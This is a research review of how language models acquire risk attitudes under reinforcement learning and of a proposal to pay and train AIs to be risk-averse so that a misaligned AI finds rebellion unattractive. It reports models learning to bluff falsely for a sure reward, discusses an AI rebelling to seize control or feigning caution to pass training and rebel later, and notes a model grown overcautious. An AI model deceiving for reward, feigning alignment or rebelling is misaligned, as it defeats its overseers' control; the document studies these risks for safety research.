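Models don't always learn to judge each problem separately. *Honesty Is a Race* reports an experiment on grade-school math in which the untrained model was right 70% of the time when it answered. At that accuracy, answering and abstaining give the same average reward if the penalty for a wrong answer is 2.34. With a penalty four times as large, the model learned to abstain on at least 99% of problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. A risk-neutral agent that knew its chances on each problem would have kept answering those.

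### The checker and the lottery

The main experiment in *Honesty Is a Race* used logic puzzles. Each puzzle gave some facts and rules and asked whether a certain conclusion followed. When it didn't, the researchers deliberately gave the model a guaranteed reward of 0.6 for falsely claiming that it did. The model could instead answer honestly and list everything that did follow from the facts, which earned a larger reward if the list was valid and nothing otherwise.

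Before reinforcement learning, about 77% of the model's lists were valid. In some runs, a checker tested each list. In others, a lottery rewarded honest verdicts 77% of the time, whether or not the list was valid, so the two rewards had the same average at the start. The next table shows how often the model gave the honest verdict after 100 to 160 training steps. The first column is the starting average reward for honesty divided by the guaranteed reward of 0.6.

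| Honest average ÷ sure reward | Honest with checker | Honest with lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.93 | 35% and 76% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 68% to 85% | 0% to 1% |
| 1.07 | 94% and 96% | 87% |
| 3.00 | 100% | 100% |

At a ratio of 0.95, a valid list earned 0.737, but not every list was valid, so honesty initially earned about 0.57 on average. Both kinds of training at first moved the model toward bluffing, which earned a sure 0.6. But the checker also reinforced valid lists over invalid ones. As the share of valid lists rose to about 87%, the average reward for honesty rose to about 0.64, and the model returned to it. The lottery rewarded valid and invalid lists alike, so better lists would not have increased the reward, and honesty still earned less than bluffing.

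The researchers call this a race because the lists must improve before the model stops producing them. At a ratio of 0.80, the model stopped too early. At a ratio of 0.95, validity rose by 12 points, and only about 1 point of that came from the model attempting easier puzzles.

The same training rule produced both outcomes by favoring whichever option currently had the higher average reward, so a difference in risk attitude doesn't explain why they were opposite. By the time the models trained with the checker came to prefer the gamble, its average reward had risen above the sure option's 0.6. An observer who knew only the starting odds might call these models risk-seeking, because at those odds the gamble averaged 0.57.

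The lottery runs test risk attitude better because their odds never changed. An agent with the utility function √x would have bluffed at every ratio below about 1.29, but the lottery run at 1.07 stayed mostly honest. An agent with the utility function x² would have been honest at any ratio above 0.88, but all five lottery runs at 0.93 and 0.95 ended in bluffing. The models therefore behaved roughly as risk-neutral agents would. This agrees with the theory, since the researchers used mean-centering without group normalization. However, only one lottery run was just above the threshold.

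According to the paper's calculations, a model trained with group normalization would switch to honesty as soon as a valid list earned slightly more than the guaranteed 0.6, even though the average was only 77% as large. Nobody has tested this prediction.

Other examples in the training set can also hide the effect of the rewards. When two models were trained to find bugs in programs, they learned from the correct programs to answer "correct," and began giving that answer for buggy programs too. At a ratio of 1.25, one model stopped reporting bugs and the other reported only 7% of them, before both partly recovered. At a ratio of 3, what they learned from the buggy programs affected their answers on correct ones instead, and both models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

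A model trained first with a generous reward for honesty can stay mostly honest after a switch to a modest one. On harder logic puzzles, the researchers first rewarded only answers with valid proofs or lists, which raised the share of valid lists from 66% to 77%. They then switched to a reward at which honesty would have been worth only 0.92 times the sure amount for the original model. After 160 more steps, the trained model gave the honest verdict on 78% to 82% of puzzles, compared with 20% to 47% for models trained on that reward from the beginning.

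## Which risk attitudes trained language models show, and whether risk aversion can be trained

Recent language models are close to risk-neutral when they choose between small gambles with stated odds, and several leading ones become more cautious as the stakes rise. Nobody has traced either pattern to a particular training objective. Researchers can make models much more risk-averse about money, but so far they have done it with examples and written descriptions, not by rewarding models for the results of their own bets.

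### Questionnaires, lotteries and stated prices

The simplest test is a questionnaire. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* gave a 13-question form from financial planning to six models: two base models (trained only to predict text), their instruction-tuned versions, a math model and a reasoning model. One question offers a choice between $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 and a 5% chance of $100,000. Riskier answers score more points. All six models scored between 22 and 28, which the form classes as average.

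An average score means only that a model answers like a typical person, although the study describes these models as risk-neutral. A risk-neutral agent would choose the 5% chance of $100,000, which is worth $5,000 on average. The scores depended heavily on the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 23 with a plain prompt, 45 when the prompt encouraged boldness and 16 when it encouraged caution.

The same study also had each model choose between randomly generated pairs of lotteries, and looked for the utility function that best predicted its choices. The best function predicted 94% and 83% of choices for the two instruction-tuned models, but only 70% and 75% for the base models and 60% for the reasoning model. Guessing would get about 50%. The base and reasoning models' choices may be too erratic to count as a risk attitude at all. The study links the poor fit partly to training on human preferences.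 But its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, was trained to imitate answers from DeepSeek-R1 and had no reinforcement learning of its own, so its result isn't evidence about reinforcement learning.

Experimenters can also ask a model for its certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount it values as much as a gamble. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) did this with Gemma-2-9B for gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100. They compared its answers with a chain of 3,000 choices, each between the gamble it had last chosen and a new random one. The gambles a model likes best stay in such a chain longest. The choices gave a more detailed picture of the model's preferences than the certainty equivalents it stated.

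### Newer models are closer to expected value

In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, play a gambling game. Each model played 30 sessions of 90 rounds, choosing each time between a guaranteed result and a coin flip. The later models gambled more, and GPT-4.1 gambled about as often as the 747 people who played the original game.

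The researchers fitted a choice model to separate the possible reasons a language model gambles more often. Loss aversion, the extra weight given to losses over gains of the same size, fell over the series and was absent in GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 also had the strongest tendency to take gambles that could win, whatever their value. The curvature of the utility function, which the study calls risk aversion, did not change significantly (p = 0.074). But extra weight on losses also lowers the certainty equivalent of a gamble that can lose, so as that weight fell, the later models became less risk-averse in points on such gambles.

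*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest measurements. In its basic test, a model chooses between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount that varies from 5 to 15. The tokens have no use outside the game. Because the sure amounts are whole numbers, a risk-neutral model gets an estimated certainty equivalent of about 9.5 instead of 10. The estimate was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

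Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models simply calculate each option's expected value. Their evidence is that older models came closer to risk neutrality when the prompt made this calculation easier, by listing all the sure amounts together or by letting the model reason before answering. GPT-5.6 Sol also had the same certainty equivalent whether the tokens were for itself, a person or another AI.

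Claude Opus 5, by contrast, was risk-averse, with a certainty equivalent of 9.1 tokens when it chose for itself, 9.5 for another AI and 8.0 for a person. Claude Opus 5.5 was even more risk-averse and often refused to choose. More capable models therefore don't all become risk-neutral, and differences in how companies train them may matter.

Higher stakes changed even GPT-5.6 Sol's risk attitude. Mikaelson and colleagues offered the models gambles that paid either half or one and a half times their average payout, and raised that average from $10 to $10 million. The next table shows how far each model's certainty equivalent fell below the average.

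| Model | $10 average | $10 million average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% |
| Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick | at most 4% | at most 4% |

This increase in caution is still much smaller than constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) would produce. A CARA agent that discounted the $10 gamble by 5% would have a risk-aversion coefficient of α ≈ 0.04 per dollar. The same agent would discount the $10 million gamble by 50%, valuing it at only $17 more than its worst outcome of $5 million.

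All these gambles had even odds, so the results don't show how the models treat rare disasters. Even odds are also a poor test of the sign rule, by which GRPO favors the option that wins more often when a group shares one draw. At even odds each option wins half the time, so a model that followed this rule would have no reason to switch at any particular sure amount. The sharp switches near the gamble's average payoff are some evidence against the rule, but gambles with a 40% or 60% chance of winning would test it directly.

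Choices between lotteries also don't necessarily predict what a model does in work tasks. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) uses more realistic choices, such as one between a well-tested patch and an ambitious rewrite that has a higher expected benefit but might introduce serious bugs. These scenarios don't include the odds, so a model could pick the patch because it is risk-averse or just because it assigns the rewrite a high probability of failure.

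### Before and after reinforcement learning

Comparing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.6 can't isolate the effect of a training objective, because the two models differ in size, data and every stage of training. An early study, *AI as Decision-Maker* (2024), varied a single stage by fine-tuning Mistral models to be harmless, helpful and honest. The fine-tuned models put less money into a risky investment. But some of the training questions may have been about risk, as the study points out, so the models may have learned caution from the content of the examples.

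*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models and found two clusters. Reasoning models chose much like an agent that maximizes its expected payoff, regardless of the order of the options or whether the prompt described gains or losses. Conversational models were less consistent, and their choices depended more on the prompt's wording. In pairs of open models from the same family, the version trained for mathematical reasoning always came closer to maximizing expected payoff.

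Reinforcement learning is an obvious possible cause, since developers use it to train reasoning models. The researchers could check this with Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The models first imitate worked answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), then learn to favor the better of two given answers (direct preference optimization, or DPO), and finally go through reinforcement learning. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), this last stage uses a variant of GRPO with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty, on about 105,000 prompts.

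Neither the DPO stage nor the reinforcement learning stage showed a systematic effect on the models' choices. Ge and colleagues suggest that the difference between reasoning and conversational models may arise earlier, when the models learn to imitate different kinds of answers. If so, the reasoning models' risk neutrality comes from worked examples of careful calculation rather than from a training objective that depends only on average reward.

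Of the published comparisons, this one comes closest to testing the training objective, but it is a weak test. After the first stage, the thinking models already chose almost perfectly by expected payoff, at least when the prompt stated the odds, so reinforcement learning could do little to bring their choices closer to that standard.

The test also contained only three pairs of gambles, each in a version with gains and a version with losses:

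| Option A | Average | Option B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 33 | 34% chance of 96 | 32.6 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 4,000 | sure 3,500 | 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 0.7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.8 |

A risk-neutral agent picks A, A and B on the three pairs. So do a risk-averse agent with the utility function x^0.75 and a risk-seeking agent with x^1.2. Any exponent between about 0.73 and 1.24 gives the same answers in both versions, so reinforcement learning could have shifted the models' risk attitude within that range without changing any of their choices.

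Other Olmo 3 models would better isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the developers applied it directly to the base model, skipping the two earlier stages. They made separate versions for math, code and instruction following. An experimenter could compare the certainty equivalents of the base model and the math version. Any consistent gap would come from the reinforcement learning stage, but separating the effect of group normalization would take a second run without it. The base model's choices may also be too erratic for a clear comparison.

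### Why make AIs risk-averse about resources

In a proposal for Forethought, Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill consider the possibility that an AI ends up with goals its developers didn't intend, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Such an AI has little to lose by rebelling, so they suggest paying AIs for their work and letting them spend the money as they like, subject to some vetting. But if the AI is risk-neutral in resources and thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning control of the universe, the developer would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from rebelling.

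A risk-averse AI would accept far less. Take a CARA agent with α = 0.01 per dollar that gives a rebellion a 50% chance of success and expects to end up with nothing if it fails. The agent also gives the developer a 51% chance of actually paying a promised sum x. Its utility can't exceed 1, so rebelling is worth at most 0.5 however large the prize. Cooperating is worth 0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)), which is more than 0.5 when

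x > 100 × ln(0.51/(0.51 − 0.50)) ≈ $393.

For an AI that discounts the future at 10% a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day has the same value.

The required sum depends on how much the AI trusts the developer to pay. If the AI thinks there is a 75% chance the developer will pay, about $110 is enough. If it thinks payment is no more likely than a successful rebellion, no sum is enough. The scheme therefore can't restrain an AI that is nearly certain it would win. Thornley and MacAskill expect less confident AIs to come first, and would pay those AIs to reveal any unintended goals and to do safety research.

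An AI can also be too risk-averse. If it must choose between stealing $10 with a 99% chance of success and cooperating for a 51% chance of $394, it cooperates when α = 0.01 but steals when α is above about 0.07. If α were 10,000 times smaller than 0.01, the payment needed for cooperation would still be only about $3.9 million, so the developer has a wide range of acceptable values to aim for.

Thornley and MacAskill prefer CARA to other kinds of risk aversion for several reasons. Its utility has an upper limit, so no prize is large enough to justify every risk. A CARA agent also doesn't become more willing to take risks as it gets richer. And if it refuses a bet, it refuses any number of independent repetitions of that bet, so many copies of it wouldn't agree to gamble together. By contrast, the earlier agent that was rewarded with the square root of its final total preferred 100 gambles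 to 100 sure payments, because the gambles mostly averaged out.

Thornley and MacAskill argue that a cautious AI can still manage other people's money well if its pay makes its utility rise linearly with the client's wealth. The AI will then be risk-neutral about the client's wealth and risk-averse about its own. They note that employers already solve this problem with hedge fund traders, who are cautious about their own wealth but have bonuses that encourage them to be closer to risk-neutral with the fund's.

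### A payment rule that links dollars to reward

Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning, or PARL, applies the same idea to training. The developer leaves the reward as it is, pays the AI a sum that depends on the reward, and lets the AI see each payment. The payments should make the AI's utility from money rise in proportion to its reward r. For an AI that starts with no money and receives a single reward, this means

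1 − exp(−αP) = βr, so P = −(1/α) ln(1 − βr),

where P is the payment and β is a scale that the developer chooses. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.5, the rule gives these payments:

| Reward | Utility of the payment | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $0 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | $22 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | $29 |
| 0.55 | 0.275 | $32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | $69 |

The first $29 earns half a point of reward, and the next $40 earns another half point. An AI that maximizes its average reward is therefore indifferent between a sure $29 and a coin flip that pays $69 or nothing, which is worth about $35 on average.

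Suppose the AI can choose between a sure reward of 0.55 and an even chance of 1 or 0, which in dollars means a sure $32 or a coin flip for $69. An AI that maximizes its average dollars takes the flip, but the flip's average reward is only 0.5, so ordinary training on expected reward discourages that choice. PARL computes the money from the reward, the reverse of the earlier examples, so developers could add it to existing training tasks.

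The rule needs an adjustment when an episode contains several rewards, because money the AI has already earned lowers the utility of the next dollar. With β = 0.25, a first reward of 1 pays $29 and a second pays $41. With β = 0.5, no finite payment would be enough for the second reward, because the AI's utility would have to reach its upper limit of 1. The developer therefore has to cap the rewards and choose a small enough β. A negative reward results in a fine.

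Pass/fail rewards take only two values, so the rule can't favor any risk attitude. Length penalties and graded tasks allow more values, and Forethought suggests also letting the AI bet on its own success.

For example, suppose a bet raises the reward for passing from 1 to 1.2 and lowers the reward for failing from 0 to −0.3. The bet increases the AI's average reward only if its chance of passing is above 60%. In dollars, the bet raises the payment for passing from $69 to $92 and replaces the $0 for failing with a $14 fine. An AI that maximizes its average dollars therefore bets whenever its chance of passing is above 39%. If its chance is between 39% and 60%, betting lowers its average reward, so training can correct it. The developer doesn't need to know the AI's chance of passing, because the payments depend only on the bet and the result.

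### An agent that ignores the money

PARL guarantees that the policy with the highest expected reward also has the highest expected utility from money. The AI may still not learn to care about money, because an AI that ignores its payments and seeks only reward makes the same choices in training as a CARA agent that seeks only dollars. Both take the sure 0.55 over the coin flip, and both bet on themselves only when their chance of passing is above 60%. Training can't favor either agent, because they earn the same reward in every episode.

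The two could behave very differently after training. If someone offered each a choice between $40 and a 50% chance of $100, with no reward attached, the CARA agent would take the $40. We can't tell from the reward-seeker's training what it would do. PARL discourages an AI from acting on risk-neutral preferences about dollars, but gives it no reason to pay attention to dollars.

Thornley and MacAskill argue that training on real resources should also shape what an AI ultimately wants. An AI that wants only paperclips, values each one equally and can turn every dollar into the same number of paperclips would be risk-neutral in dollars. If training makes it risk-averse in dollars, one of these must change, and they think its final goal is the most likely to change. The argument assumes that the AI's choices in training express what it wants to do with the money. It doesn't apply to an AI that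 only pursues reward, or to one that acts cautious because it wants to pass its training and rebel later.

They acknowledge the second possibility, but hope that an AI would learn risk aversion before it became capable of such deception, because the target is simple. They cite an experiment in which Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles by training it once on 32 examples. But those examples showed the model which gamble to choose, whereas PARL would reward it only for the results of its actions.

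Researchers could test whether PARL teaches a model anything about money by training two copies on the same tasks and rewards. One copy would receive PARL payments, and the other $69 for each point of reward. The researchers would then measure both copies' dollar certainty equivalents, using gambles that carried no reward. If PARL works, the first copy should value a coin flip for $69 at about $29 and the second at about $35. If both copies gave the same answers, the form of the payment would have made no difference.

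PARL's success would also depend on the training rule, because its guarantee concerns expected reward, which GRPO doesn't maximize when the sign rule applies. Larger rewards always bring larger payments, so an AI that learned the sign rule would also apply it to dollars. It would take a 60% chance of $69 over a sure $60, although a CARA agent with α = 0.01 values that gamble at only about $36. To produce CARA with PARL, a developer would therefore need to drop the division by the standard deviation or give each answer its own draw.

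### From small stakes to astronomical ones

Developers can't offer an AI a real chance to take over the world during training, so its risk aversion has to generalize from much smaller gambles. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues built a benchmark to measure this generalization in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026). They trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of at most $100 and tested it on choices with prizes 98 orders of magnitude larger. The test offered a choice between a "Cooperate" option, with a higher probability of a modest gain, and an alternative with a lower probability of an enormous gain.

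| Training on small gambles | Chose "Cooperate" at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| SFT | about 70% |
| Tie training | about 70% |
| DPO | 52% |
| Activation steering | 39% |

SFT used worked answers that applied a CARA utility function with α = 0.01. Tie training was the same, except that some questions had two or three equally good options. DPO used pairs of answers in which the preferred one followed CARA and the rejected one maximized expected value. Activation steering adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity as it answers, without changing its parameters. The researchers found similar effects in four other models, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

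This is a large improvement, but even with the best methods, about three choices in ten were still wrong. A model with a 30% chance of rebelling at each of ten independent opportunities would have only a 3% chance of cooperating every time. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the method isn't yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe.

High stakes also make the right answer easier to guess. With α = 0.01, $1,000 has a utility of 0.99995, so a CARA agent treats all large prizes as almost equally good. The correct choice is then usually the option with the lowest chance of failure. A model could get such questions right by always choosing the option most likely to succeed, without learning to weigh a prize against its probability. That model would also choose a near-certain $10 from stealing over a smaller chance of $394 from cooperating. A good test therefore needs to include gambles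 that a moderately risk-averse agent should accept.

Other results suggest that learned risk attitudes transfer unevenly. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, DPO taught models to follow a chosen utility function fairly accurately, while putting up to 40 examples in the prompt did not. With DPO, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct matched 92% of the choices generated by a logarithmic utility function, close to the 94% maximum that the noisy labels allowed. Training on a risk-seeking function also changed the models' answers to a questionnaire about five areas of life, but it affected answers about financial risks the most and answers about health, ethics and social life much less.

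Steering had a broader effect in experiments by Zhu and colleagues, who found a pattern in Gemma-2-9B's internal activity that tracked its choices between gambles. Adding the pattern made the model choose risky options more often, and subtracting it made the model more cautious. Steering with such patterns also changed how risky the model rated everyday acts such as cheating on an exam.

### Training a cautious character

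*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* tried to teach models a general risk-averse disposition, not answers to specific gambles. The researchers wrote short first-person descriptions of an agent with CARA preferences, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid." Each model then learned to imitate a copy of itself that had such a description in its prompt. The training used 960 open-ended situations on subjects such as personal finance and research budgets, and left out menus of gambles with stated odds.

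The test used exactly such menus. In one example, a model with $70,000 chooses between these options:

| Option | Chance of losing $70,000 | Otherwise gains | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14% | $28,000 | $14,280 |
| B | 22% | $890,000 | $678,800 |

A CARA agent with α = 0.01 picks option A, giving up about $665,000 on average to lower its chance of losing everything by 8 percentage points. The target is therefore extreme at stakes of this size.

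The researchers trained two Qwen models and two Gemma models. The Gemma models learned to behave almost exactly like their teachers, while the Qwen models improved much less on the standard menus. The order reversed when the researchers changed the format, for example by embedding the decision in a longer task or requiring a tool call. In these formats, the Qwen models with the best description made the CARA choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the models trained on gamble menus. For the Gemma models, training on menus worked at least as well as character training.

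As a side effect, Gemma-4-31B became too cautious and refused the favorable gamble on every question near the agent's point of indifference. It had learned to avoid risk without learning how much risk to accept. This matters for the proposal because such an AI might prefer a small but nearly certain theft to a larger, less certain wage.

All four models also became more willing to take a smaller reward soon over a larger one later, which would make deferred payment more expensive. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying for alignment research only once humans can judge its quality, perhaps five years later. By then, the $393 payment would have to grow to $633 at a discount rate of 10% a year, or to about $3,000 at 50%.

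### What nobody has tested with reinforcement learning

None of these methods lets a model learn from the results of its own gambles. In SFT the model learns from a worked answer, in DPO from a better and a worse answer, and in character training from a teacher that is given the description.

Reinforcement learning might not teach the same caution. A worked answer shows the model that $40 is better than a coin flip for $100, and why. Reinforcement learning would use only the reward from the option the model chose, so it would reinforce lucky gambles as well as sensible choices. The average update would still favor caution if the reward were a concave function of dollars, but noise, early commitment to one option or GRPO's normalization could interfere.

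A direct comparison would train two copies of one model on the same small gambles. One copy would learn from worked CARA answers, and the other would learn from its own results by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 − exp(−0.01w) for ending with w dollars. The experimenter would then test both copies on larger stakes, unfamiliar formats and gambles worth accepting. Both could then receive ordinary pass/fail training on math and be tested again to see whether the caution lasts.
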